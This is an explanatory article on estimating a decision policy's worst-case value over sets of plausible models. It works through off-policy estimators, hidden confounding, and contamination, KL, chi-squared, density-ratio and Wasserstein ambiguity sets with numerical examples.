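# Estimating a policy's worst-case value over a set of candidate models

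## What does it mean to evaluate a policy over a set of candidate models?

Robust policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or rule for choosing actions, would do under the least favourable of several models of the world. It calculates the policy's average result under every model that seems plausible and reports the lowest, whereas ordinary evaluation reports the average under a single model. This matters when someone must judge a treatment rule, a pricing scheme or a recommendation system before using it, with only a rough idea of how patients or customers will respond. The method draws on statistics, operations research and reinforcement learning (the study of how to choose actions from experience of their rewards).

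A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each available action, to every situation. A reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out. A model describes what the policy does not control. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) represents a model as a pair $M=(r_M,P_M)$, where $r_M$ gives the expected reward of each action in each state and $P_M$ gives the probabilities of the states that may follow. For a single decision, the model only needs to specify how often each situation arises and the expected reward of each action in it. The value of a policy $\pi$ under $M$, written $V_M(\pi)$, is its average reward if $M$ is true. With repeated decisions, it is the average total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

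Suppose a policy either succeeds, with reward 1, or fails, with reward 0. The nominal model is the model that generated the data, or the best single estimate of that model. Under the nominal model, the policy succeeds with probability 0.8, so its nominal value is $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.8$.

### Estimating a value from logged data

In practice the 0.8 has to come from data, often data that a different policy produced. A website's log shows which advertisement each visitor saw and whether the visitor clicked. As Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) stress in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, the log contains nothing about the advertisements the site did not show. Similarly, medical records give only the outcome of the treatment a patient received. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from data collected under another, which is appealing because nobody has to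 try the new policy on real patients or customers first.

One way to do it is to fit a model of the reward for every situation and action and average that model's predictions. The other way uses only the rewards in the log and corrects the proportions in which the actions occur. If the log holds $n$ rounds, each with a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ is the policy that collected them, the importance-weighted average is

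$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

The fraction is the importance weight, which is the action's probability under the evaluated policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the data-collecting policy $\mu$. The method requires $\mu$ to give nonzero probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, because no weight can make up for an action that never occurs in the log.

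Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and A succeeds with probability 0.8. The evaluated policy always takes A, and the data-collecting policy chose between A and B with a fair coin. Rounds with A then have weight $1/0.5=2$, and rounds with B have weight 0. A round contributes 2 to the sum if its action was A and A succeeded, which has probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is $2\times0.4=0.8$, which is the evaluated policy's value.

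The bias of an estimator is its expected value minus the quantity it is meant to estimate, so here the bias is zero. Its variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the estimator's own mean. One round has variance $4\times0.4-0.8^2=0.96$, and an average over ten rounds has variance 0.096, or a typical error of about 0.31. The mean squared error is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the target. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, so here it is also 0.096. If the evaluated policy had chosen the actions in all ten rounds, the mean squared error would be 0.016. The variance rises quickly as the two policies differ more. If the logging policy had chosen A only one time in ten, the weight would be 10 and the variance of a single round would be 7.36.

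A consistent estimator converges to its target as the data grow, even if it is biased on finite samples. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the standard example, the self-normalised average, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. In the coin-toss log, this is the share of successes among the rounds with A. With ten rounds, there is one chance in 1,024 that A never came up. If the analyst reports 0 in that case, the estimator falls short of 0.8 by 0.0008 on average. This bias vanishes as the log grows, and the estimator's mean squared error at ten rounds is 0.037, against 0.096 for the unbiased importance-weighted average. Nine tenths of the importance-weighted average would be an inconsistent estimator, because it converges to 0.72 instead of 0.8.

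In this example, self-normalising amounts to replacing the coin's known probability of 0.5 with the observed share of A rounds. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one-step problems of this kind, the replacement never raises the mean squared error in large samples. In small samples it can add bias.

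"Doubly robust" estimators combine a reward model with importance weights and remain unbiased if either is accurate. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) point out in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* that this is a different kind of robustness. It protects against errors in the reward model or the action probabilities when the environment does not change.

### The candidate set and the worst-case value

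All of these estimators aim at the value under the model that generated the log. Robust evaluation aims at something else. It starts from a candidate set $\mathcal U$, the set of models that the analyst regards as plausible (many authors write "ambiguity set" or "uncertainty set"), and asks for the worst-case value

$$V_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\inf_{M\in\mathcal U}V_M(\pi).$$

The infimum is the greatest number that no candidate's value falls below. For a finite list, it is the smallest value. The term is needed because an infinite set may have no smallest value. For example, the set of all success probabilities strictly above 0.6 has an infimum of 0.6 but does not contain 0.6.

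Suppose a policy succeeds with 90% of younger customers and 50% of older ones, and the three candidate models are populations in which older customers make up a quarter, half and three quarters of the total. The policy succeeds with probability 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively, so its worst-case value is 0.6. Calculating this does not require the analyst to say how likely each population is. Adding every population in between would not change the worst-case value, because each of those gives a value between 0.6 and 0.8.

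The three success probabilities are exact, not estimated from samples, so the worst-case value is 0.2 below the nominal value only because of which models are on the list. The policy's value is guaranteed to be at least 0.6 if the true model is one of the three, but the guarantee doesn't cover other models. For example, if nine tenths of the true population are older customers, the value is 0.54.

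Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the definition as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the model under which that policy performs worst. The adversary is a way to interpret the formula and doesn't imply that the real environment is hostile. Because the policy is fixed first, two policies may well have different worst models.

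### Why one model may not be enough

A model estimated from a finite record carries sampling error. Iyengar objected that practitioners ignored this error. They estimated the probabilities of moving from state to state and then computed the best policy as if the estimates were true, although that policy can be quite sensitive to small changes in them. One remedy is to include every model that the data do not rule out. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* does this by using the observed history to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance. In the success example, 80 successes in 100 direct trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.88, so the worst-case value is 0.72. With 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials, it would be 0.79. Such a set shrinks toward the nominal model as data accumulate.

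Song and Marrero's study of hypertension treatment shows how much can be lost by working with a single estimate. They looked for sets of treatments from which doctor and patient could choose freely, with a modelled loss of at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years under every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. They measured the loss against the best policy under the same forecast, which is a different criterion from the worst-case value. They could certify alternatives for 93.6% of about 32 million adults. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, the same construction met the limit for only 0.2%.

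More data of the same kind do not help when the policy will be used somewhere else. Blanchet and colleagues imagine a firm that has learned from its American customers what to recommend to whom, and now enters Europe. The mix of customers may differ, as in the example of the two age groups. Similar customers may also behave differently. For example, young, educated people may store their files in the cloud in one country but prefer flash drives in another. This second change is harder to handle because it comes from cultural or political factors that the firm has not recorded and may not be able to name. Blanchet and colleagues therefore allow every distribution within a fixed distance of the one behind the data, without describing the change any further. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, assume more structure. They consider cases such as data from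 different hospitals, allow each environment to change only the distribution of the patients' characteristics, observed and unobserved, and judge a policy by its worst performance across all the environments.

The log can also mislead about the population it came from. Off-policy evaluation normally assumes that, given the recorded situation, the choice of action was independent of how each action would have turned out. Blanchet and colleagues also make this assumption, which is called unconfoundedness. It fails when a hidden factor affects both action and outcome. Suppose half the patients are sturdy, half are frail, and the record does not say which. Treatment succeeds for 90% of the sturdy and 30% of the frail, so a policy of treating everyone has value 0.6. But the doctors can see who is frail, and they treat five sixths of the sturdy patients and one sixth of the frail. Half of all patients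 then receive treatment, and 80% of those recover. An analyst who sees only the log would find the same frequencies as in the coin-toss example, give every treated patient a weight of 2, and estimate the value as 0.8. More records would not correct this error. The sensible candidates here are the models that could have produced the log, and the lowest value among them depends on the limit we set on how strongly the hidden trait can influence the doctors. The problem does not arise if a known random rule assigned the actions, as in a properly run experiment.

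### Where the idea comes from

The principle predates these applications. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), the statistician introduced the minimisation of maximum risk in 1939 as one way to solve a general decision problem, and developed it up to *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed. Wald framed the problem in terms of losses, so his rule picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, which is equivalent to maximising the lowest expected reward. He recommended it cautiously, as "a reasonable solution" when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

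Economists later asked what preferences would lead a person to decide this way. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper published in a journal in 1989, begins with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. Each holds 100 balls, red or black. The first has fifty of each, and the mix in the second is unknown. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability fits this preference, because black and red in the second urn cannot both have a chance below one half. It does fit a set of probabilities in which the share of black balls could be anything from 30% to 70%. A $100 bet on either colour from the second urn then has a worst-case expected prize of $30, compared with $50 for the first.

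Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when that person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability measures. The two distinctive axioms are that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them, and that a person indifferent between two options finds any mixture of them at least as good as either one. The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning can be coherent, but it doesn't show how to choose the set, which in their account reflects the person's preferences. Iyengar criticized the economic literature for the same omission.

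Iyengar extended the idea to problems with many successive decisions, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both found sets of models, built from statistical estimates, for which the worst-case value takes little more computation than the ordinary value. Nilim and El Ghaoui also treated finite lists of models, like the list of three above. In 2020, Blanchet, Si and colleagues extended the approach to logged data, estimating a policy's worst-case value from rounds that another policy had generated. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) uses doubly robust estimates to find policies with a high worst-case value.

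### Evaluating a policy and searching for one

Much of this literature studies how to find the policy that maximises the worst-case value, which is a different task from evaluating a policy someone has already chosen. For example, the policy with values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a higher value under the nominal model than a policy that succeeds with probability 0.65 under all three models, but its worst-case value is lower. A search for the highest worst-case value would therefore return the second policy. Evaluating the first policy still gives 0.6, whether or not a better policy exists.

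Evaluating a policy is also easier than searching for the best one. For the sets that Blanchet and colleagues use, evaluating one policy only requires maximising a concave function of a single variable, which a computer does easily. Searching over policies at the same time is generally intractable, so they use approximate methods. A search also needs a stronger statistical guarantee. It tends to pick policies whose estimates happen to be too high, so the guarantee has to cover every policy it could have picked. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) provides a lower bound that holds with high probability for all the policies in a class at once. For a policy chosen without looking at the data, the bound only needs to hold for that policy.

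## How is the worst case over each kind of set computed?

This section starts with a policy that makes a single decision and a nominal model that the analyst knows exactly, so there is no sampling error. $R$ is the reward the policy earns and $E$ is an average under the nominal model, so $E[R]$ is the nominal value. In the running example, $R$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Finding the worst-case value means minimising the average reward over all distributions in the candidate set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this "nature's subproblem" and collect solutions for the common sets. Most sets contain infinitely many distributions, but a search over one or two numbers is usually enough.

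The worst case over a finite list of models, such as the three customer populations, needs no formula because it is the policy's lowest value under any model on the list. But a list covers only the shifts that someone thought to include. The other sets contain every model within some radius $\delta$ of the nominal model.

### Contamination and total variation

A contamination set contains every model of the form $(1-\delta)P+\delta Q$, where $P$ is the nominal model and $Q$ can be anything. The idea comes from Peter Huber's work on outliers in the 1960s, in which a given share of the data comes from an unknown source that could be anything. The worst $Q$ puts all its probability on the lowest possible reward, so the worst-case value is

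$$(1-\delta)\,E[R]+\delta\,\min R .$$

With 10% contamination, the worst-case value is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0=0.72$. Arbitrary new customers may replace a tenth of the population, but the other nine tenths keep the nominal mix, so no outcome can lose more than a tenth of its nominal probability.

The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A total variation set of radius 0.1 therefore also lets a tenth of the probability move, but the adversary chooses which tenth. The worst choice takes it from the best outcomes and moves it to the outcome with the lowest reward. In the example, the probability of success falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and so does the value. Contamination lowers the value less because a fifth of the customers it replaces would have failed anyway.

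When rewards take many values, the adversary has to know where the best tenth begins. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the total variation set that comes down to choosing a cap $c$ on the reward:

$$\max_{c}\;\bigl\{E[\min(R,c)]-\delta\,(c-\min R)\bigr\}.$$

The best cap leaves a share $\delta$ of the outcomes above it. In the example, the expression is $0.8c - 0.1c = 0.7c$ for caps up to 1 and decreases for larger caps, so the best cap is 1 and the worst-case value is again 0.70.

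*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a short proof that every contaminated mixture lies inside the total variation set of the same radius. The worst-case value over the total variation set is therefore never higher than over the contamination set. The same argument shows that if losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for both sets, however small the radius, because the adversary can move its share of the probability to ever larger losses. These sets therefore make sense only for rewards with a known lower bound.

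### The Kullback–Leibler set

For the next few sets it helps to describe a candidate model by its density ratio $w$, the probability it gives an outcome divided by the outcome's nominal probability. The candidate's average reward is then $E[wR]$, and since its probabilities add up to one, $E[w]=1$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the candidate from the nominal model is $E[w\log w]$, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Blanchet and colleagues use this divergence for their set, which makes the worst-case value

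$$\inf_{w\ge 0}\;E[wR]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[w]=1,\quad E[w\log w]\le\delta .$$

The unknown here is a whole function, with one weight for every outcome. Four steps reduce it to a single number.

First, pick any $a>0$ and add $a\,(E[w\log w]-\delta)$ to the objective. For a model inside the set this term is zero or negative, so

$$E[wR]\;\ge\;E[wR]+a\,E[w\log w]-a\delta .$$

Second, define a particular set of weights, $w_a=e^{-R/a}/Z_a$, where $Z_a=E[e^{-R/a}]$ makes them average to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R=-a\log w_a-a\log Z_a$. Substituting this for $R$ turns the first two terms on the right into

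$$E[wR]+a\,E[w\log w]=a\,E\!\left[w\log\frac{w}{w_a}\right]-a\log Z_a .$$

Third, notice that the expectation on the right is itself a KL divergence, between the candidate and the model with weights $w_a$. It cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves a bound that holds for every model in the set and every positive $a$:

$$E[wR]\;\ge\;-a\log E[e^{-R/a}]-a\delta .$$

Fourth, choose $a$ so that the weights $w_a$ have divergence exactly $\delta$. That model belongs to the set, the added term in the first step vanishes, and so does the divergence dropped in the third. Both inequalities become equalities, and the worst-case value is

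$$\max_{a\ge0}\;\bigl\{-a\log E[e^{-R/a}]-a\delta\bigr\}.$$

The number $a$ is a multiplier that sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The expression in braces is concave in $a$, and its slope is the divergence of $w_a$ minus $\delta$, so the maximum is where the reweighted model is on the edge of the set. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) use this condition in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They note that for rewards between 0 and 1 the best $a$ is at most $1/\delta$, because the first term never exceeds $E[R]$ and any larger $a$ would make the whole expression negative. Blanchet and colleagues find the maximum by Newton's method, which needs only the first two derivatives.

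In the example with $\delta=0.1$, the expression to maximise is $-a\log(0.8e^{-1/a}+0.2)-0.1a$. It equals 0.538 at $a=0.5$, 0.6046 at $a=1$ and 0.556 at $a=2$. The maximum is about 0.605, at $a\approx1.04$. The third step showed that every $a$ gives a lower bound, so someone who stops the search early reports a value that is too low, never too high. (This comfort depends on knowing the nominal model. Errors in an estimated one behave differently.)

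The derivation also gives the worst model, which multiplies each outcome's nominal probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-R/a}$. Here, failures get weight 1.98 and successes 0.76, so the probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 0.395. At this value of $a$, each extra unit of reward divides the weight by about 2.6. The weight depends only on the reward, so two patients of different ages for whom the policy earns the same reward get the same weight, even if a shift is more plausible in one age group than in the other.

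The multiplier reaches zero at large radii. The model in which the policy always fails has divergence $\log(1/0.2)\approx1.61$ from the nominal model, so once $\delta$ reaches 1.61, the set includes it and the worst-case value is 0. Blanchet and colleagues cover this case by defining the expression at $a=0$ as the lowest reward the nominal model allows.

### Chi-squared and other f-divergences

The chi-squared divergence measures the squared departure of the weights from one, $E[(w-1)^2]$. Since the weights average to one, a candidate changes the mean reward by $E[(w-1)(R-E[R])]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this product is no larger in size than the square root of $\delta$ times the variance of the reward. The worst-case value is therefore at least

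$$E[R]-\sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)} .$$

The bound is exact if the weights $w=1-\sqrt{\delta/\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,(R-E[R])$, which fall linearly as the reward rises, are never negative. In the example, the variance is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so with $\delta=0.1$ the value drops by $\sqrt{0.016}\approx0.126$, to 0.674, and the weights are 0.84 for successes and 1.63 for failures. When the radius is so large that this formula would give the best outcomes negative weights, the true worst model gives them weight zero, and the bound is too pessimistic. In the example this happens only beyond $\delta=4$, where the worst-case value is already 0.

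KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences. Each one has the form $E[f(w)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$: $s\log s-s+1$ for KL, $(s-1)^2$ for chi-squared and $\tfrac12|s-1|$ for total variation. (The extra $-s+1$ in the KL function averages to zero.) The general problem has two constraints, so it needs two multipliers, $a$ for the divergence and $b$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. With the multipliers fixed, the adversary can choose the weight of each outcome separately, by minimising $wR+a f(w)-bw$. The outcome is

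$$\sup_{a\ge0,\;b}\;\Bigl\{\,b-a\delta-a\,E\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{b-R}{a}\right)\right]\Bigr\},\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\{ts-f(s)\}.$$

For KL, $f^*(t)=e^t-1$, and maximising over $b$ by hand recovers the single-multiplier formula. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the expression for general $f$ equals the worst-case value if the radius is positive, $f$ is continuous at 1, and the candidates assign probability only to outcomes with positive nominal probability.

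The choice of $f$ also determines which rewards the method can handle. Chi-squared requires only a finite variance, while KL requires $E[e^{-R/a}]$ to be finite for some $a$. If very large losses are not rare enough, this expectation is infinite for every $a$, and the KL worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.

### Bounds on the density ratio

An alternative is to limit every weight directly. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) requires $1/L\le w\le L$ for some $L\ge1$, so each outcome is between $1/L$ and $L$ times as likely as under the nominal model. The paper lets $L$ vary with the situation and the action. $L$ replaces the radius, and $L=1$ leaves only the nominal model.

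The worst case involves the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level $\tau$ it is the average of the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. If the boundary cuts through a group of equal outcomes, only the part needed to fill the share counts. Bennett and colleagues define it by the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)=\max_b\;\bigl\{b+\tau^{-1}E[\min(0,R-b)]\bigr\}.$$

To see where it comes in, split each weight into the part that the lower bound guarantees and the rest:

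$$w=\frac1L+\Bigl(1-\frac1L\Bigr)v .$$

The lower bound on $w$ says that $v\ge0$. Since $w$ averages to one, so does $v$. The upper bound $w\le L$ becomes

$$v\;\le\;\frac{L-1/L}{1-1/L}=L+1 .$$

The adversary wants $E[vR]$ as low as possible. It should therefore give the lowest rewards the maximum weight, $L+1$, until the average of one is used up. This happens after a share $1/(L+1)$ of the outcomes, and everything better gets $v=0$. The minimum of $E[vR]$ is then the average of that worst share, and the worst-case value is

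$$\frac1L\,E[R]+\Bigl(1-\frac1L\Bigr)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(L+1)}(R).$$

With $L=2$, the relevant share is one third. The worst third of outcomes in the example consists of all the failures, with probability 0.2, and successes with probability 0.133, so its average is $0.133/0.333=0.4$. The worst-case value is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.60$. A direct calculation gives the same value. Doubling the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves 0.6 for success. The weight on success is then 0.75, which is above the lower limit of 0.5, so this change is allowed.

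This set suits logs with hidden factors. In the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients, the estimate of the success rate from the weighted log was 0.8, but the true rate was 0.6. The true probability of failure is therefore 2 times the estimated one, and the true probability of success is 0.75 times the estimated one, so a set with $L=2$ contains the true model and its worst case is exactly 0.6. With $L=1.5$, the worst case would have been 0.70, which is higher than the true rate.

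### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

Suppose the treatment could also do harm, with reward $-1$, but the nominal model gives harm probability zero. The contamination worst case falls from 0.72 to $0.72-0.1=0.62$, because the unknown tenth of patients may now all come to harm. The total variation worst case falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The KL, chi-squared and density-ratio worst cases don't change. A candidate that gives harm any positive probability has an infinite density ratio there, and infinite KL and chi-squared divergences, so these sets exclude it at any finite radius or bound.

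*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier survey with the same title as the one by Kuhn and colleagues, names two ways the list of possible outcomes can change. "Popping" is when an outcome with no nominal probability gains some in the worst case, and "suppressing" is when an outcome with positive nominal probability loses all of it. KL and chi-squared sets can suppress outcomes but never pop them. In the example, the KL set suppresses success at a radius of 1.61 and the chi-squared set does so at 4. Density-ratio bounds do neither, since success always keeps at least $1/L$ of its probability.

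If the two models in the KL divergence are swapped, models in the set must keep every nominal outcome but may add new ones. The swap also changes the result slightly for the original two outcomes, from 0.605 to 0.590 at radius 0.1, so readers have to check which version an author uses. Definitions of the total variation set also differ. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature restricts it to outcomes that the nominal model allows, which would give 0.70 instead of 0.60 in the harm example.

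Contamination and unrestricted total variation allow new outcomes but treat them all as equally close. Under both, a patient aged 61 and a patient aged 95 are the same distance from a trial that enrolled only 60-year-olds. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are.

### The Wasserstein set

Kuhn and colleagues explain the distance with two piles of sand. Each model is a pile, and the distance between them is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other, where moving a unit of sand from $x$ to $y$ costs the distance $d(x,y)$. A Wasserstein set contains every model that the adversary can reach from the nominal one with an effort of at most $\delta$. Write $R(y)$ for the expected reward at outcome $y$ and $X$ for an outcome drawn from the nominal model. The worst-case value is

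$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Bigl\{-\lambda\delta+E\Bigl[\inf_{y}\bigl(R(y)+\lambda\,d(X,y)\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves each nominal outcome to the point that minimizes the reward plus $\lambda$ times the distance moved. That point may have zero probability under the nominal model.

For the success example, put success and failure one unit apart. Failures stay where they are. Each success contributes 1 if the adversary leaves it in place or $\lambda$ if the adversary moves it to failure, so the expression is $-0.1\lambda+0.8\min(1,\lambda)$. It peaks at $\lambda=1$ with a value of 0.70, the same as total variation. The two values differ when harm is possible. If harm lies one unit beyond failure, moving a success there covers two units of distance and lowers the reward by two, so the adversary may use the new outcome but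 gains nothing from it, and the worst-case value stays at 0.70.

Suppose that every patient in a trial is 60 years old, and that the policy's success rate is 0.8 at that age and falls by 0.02 with each further year. The worst case in a Wasserstein set with a radius of five years is a population aged 65, where the value is 0.70. A KL set around the trial's age distribution contains no other age distribution, so its worst case over shifts in age is still 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues describe a shortcut for this kind of problem, which is that the worst-case value is at least the nominal value minus the radius times the steepest rate at which the reward changes with distance. Here the shortcut gives $0.8-5\times0.02=0.70$, which is the exact worst case for the Wasserstein set.

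Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, argue against KL with a constructed example. They compare two distributions of a patient risk index with a nominal one. Both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from it, although one is easier for the policy because it has fewer high-risk patients, and the other is much like the nominal population. Their Wasserstein distances from the nominal distribution are 2.07 and 1.42 respectively, so the similar population counts as closer. KL ignores how far apart the risk levels are, which is a drawback only when the analyst has a meaningful distance between outcomes. Any distance assigned between outcomes such as "clicked" and "bought" is a convention.

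*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares worst-case distributions in a problem with uncertain demand. Under the Wasserstein set, they had roughly the intuitive shapes described in the paper, such as a spike at low demand and a heavy tail at high demand, whereas under a divergence set they broke into disconnected pieces. The divergence was the reversed form of KL, known as Burg entropy, and the shapes were judged by eye, so the comparison supports the general point but doesn't settle which set a given policy evaluation should use.

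The worst case is harder to compute over Wasserstein sets than over KL sets. The KL formula averages one exponential per outcome, while the Wasserstein formula contains a separate minimisation for every nominal outcome, over all the outcomes it could be moved to. Shen and colleagues point out that this is hard to solve in general. The analyst must also know the reward at outcomes nobody has observed, since the adversary may move probability there. If there are finitely many outcomes, the problem is a linear program with a variable for each pair of origin and destination, so a thousand outcomes require a million variables. For continuous outcomes, even computing the Wasserstein distance can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that with squared distances this is #P-hard, even when one of the two distributions has only two points. This means it is at least as hard as a class of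 counting problems believed to have no fast solution.

Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing the inner optimum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With $m$ possible outcomes and a smoothing parameter $\eta$, the error is at most $\log(m)/\eta$, or about 0.046 when $m$ and $\eta$ are both 100. In terms of rewards, the smoothed minimum is never below the true one, so the resulting value can be too high. A cautious analyst would subtract the possible error. They tried both methods on records from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin on 19,435 patients. At radius 0.1, a linear program on part of the support gave a worst-case expected cost of 0.79, while the smoothed method gave 1.05. Smoothing alone can only lower the computed cost, so the higher figure probably comes from the patient profiles that the linear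 program left out, or from the approximate search for the multiplier.

Both f-divergence and Wasserstein sets are commonly used, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats them as the canonical examples.

### Why equal radii are not equally cautious

A radius of 0.1 has given 0.72, 0.70, 0.674 and 0.605 for the same policy. It would be wrong to conclude that KL is the most pessimistic distance, because the order depends on the radius:

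| Radius | Contamination | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.742 |
| 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.674 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.517 | 0.339 |

At 0.01, KL gives the lowest value. At 0.5, total variation does, and chi-squared has gone from second lowest to highest.

The radius measures something different for each kind of set. A total variation radius is an amount of probability, and the loss grows in proportion to it. The chi-squared divergence is an average of squares, so the loss grows with the square root of the radius. Cutting the radius from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore divides the total variation loss by 100 but the chi-squared loss by only 10. KL behaves like chi-squared at small radii, with a loss of about $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. A Wasserstein radius has units, so five years and sixty months describe the same set.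 When distances are squared, its scale also depends on whether the definition takes the square root of the total effort. Xu and colleagues take the root and Shen and colleagues do not, so a radius of 0.1 in the success example gives 0.79 under Xu's definition and 0.70 under Shen's.

*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) compares sets by how quickly the worst-case cost rises as the set's radius increases from zero. For total variation, this rate is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. For chi-squared and KL, the rate is measured against the square root of the radius and is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. Policies that succeed with probability 0.99 and 0.8 have the same reward gap, but the first has about a quarter of the standard deviation. At radius 0.1, the worst-case value of the 0.99 policy is 0.89 under total variation, 0.92 under KL and 0.96 under chi-squared.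 Total variation gives the lowest of these three values, although it gave the highest for the 0.8 policy.

Radii chosen to give the same worst-case value for one policy can give different values for another, so matching them this way does not put the sets on a common scale. For the 0.8 policy, a worst-case value of 0.70 requires a radius of 0.125 for contamination, 0.1 for total variation, 0.0625 for chi-squared and 0.028 for KL, or $L=1.5$ for the density ratio. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the same settings give 0.44 for contamination, 0.40 for total variation, about 0.38 for both chi-squared and KL, and 0.33 for the density-ratio bounds.

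## Biased relative to which target, and what does the bias buy?

Whether an estimate of 0.605 is biased for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time depends on the target. A robust evaluation has three possible targets: the nominal value $V_0$, the worst-case value $V_{\mathcal U}$ and the deployment value $V_{\text{new}}$. The deployment value is the policy's average reward in the environment where someone eventually uses it, which nobody knows at the time of the evaluation.

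Let $\hat V$ be an estimate computed from a sample, and $E[\hat V]$ its average over repeated samples. Its error relative to the worst-case value has two parts:

$$\hat V-V_{\mathcal U}=\underbrace{(\hat V-E[\hat V])}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(E[\hat V]-V_{\mathcal U})}_{\text{estimation bias}} .$$

The errors relative to the other two targets contain one more term:

$$\hat V-V_0=\text{noise}+\text{estimation bias}-(V_0-V_{\mathcal U}),$$

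$$\hat V-V_{\text{new}}=\text{noise}+\text{estimation bias}-(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\mathcal U}).$$

The bracket $V_0-V_{\mathcal U}$ is the robustness gap. It depends on the policy, the nominal model and the set, not on the number of observations. The bracket $V_{\text{new}}-V_{\mathcal U}$ is a safety margin. It is nonnegative if the new environment belongs to the candidate set, but can be negative otherwise.

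The policy with a nominal value of 0.8 has a worst-case value of 0.605 over a KL set of radius 0.1. Suppose an analyst estimates the worst case from 10,000 direct trials with the plug-in estimator, which treats the observed frequencies as the nominal model. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.005, and its mean squared error is about 0.00003 relative to the worst-case value and 0.038 relative to the nominal value. The estimator is consistent for the worst-case value, so more trials would shrink the first error toward zero, but the estimate would stay about 0.195 below the nominal value. For logged data, Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for their estimator, which converges to the worst-case value with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The plain success rate is unbiased for the nominal value but overstates the worst-case value by 0.195 on average.

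Neither the worst-case value of 0.605 nor the success rate of 0.8 is a forecast of the deployment value. If the policy succeeds with probability 0.7 in the new environment, and that environment is in the set, the worst-case value is too low by 0.095 and the success rate is too high by 0.1. If the policy succeeds with probability 0.55, the environment is outside the set and the worst-case value is also too high, by 0.055. The benefit of the robustness gap is that the worst-case value is never too high as long as the environment stays within the set.

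A firm that searches for a robust policy gives up some value if the environment doesn't change, and Blanchet and colleagues compare this loss to an insurance premium. If the policy has already been chosen, reporting 0.605 loses nothing, because the policy still succeeds 80% of the time in the old environment. The loss occurs when the lower figure changes a decision. Someone who rejects this policy for one that succeeds with probability 0.65 everywhere gives up 0.15 in success probability if the environment stays the same.

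Any benefit from estimation bias is of a different kind. In the coin-toss log, self-normalising the average introduced a tiny bias but greatly reduced the mean squared error, because it lowered the variance without changing the target.

### The gap and the variance of the reward

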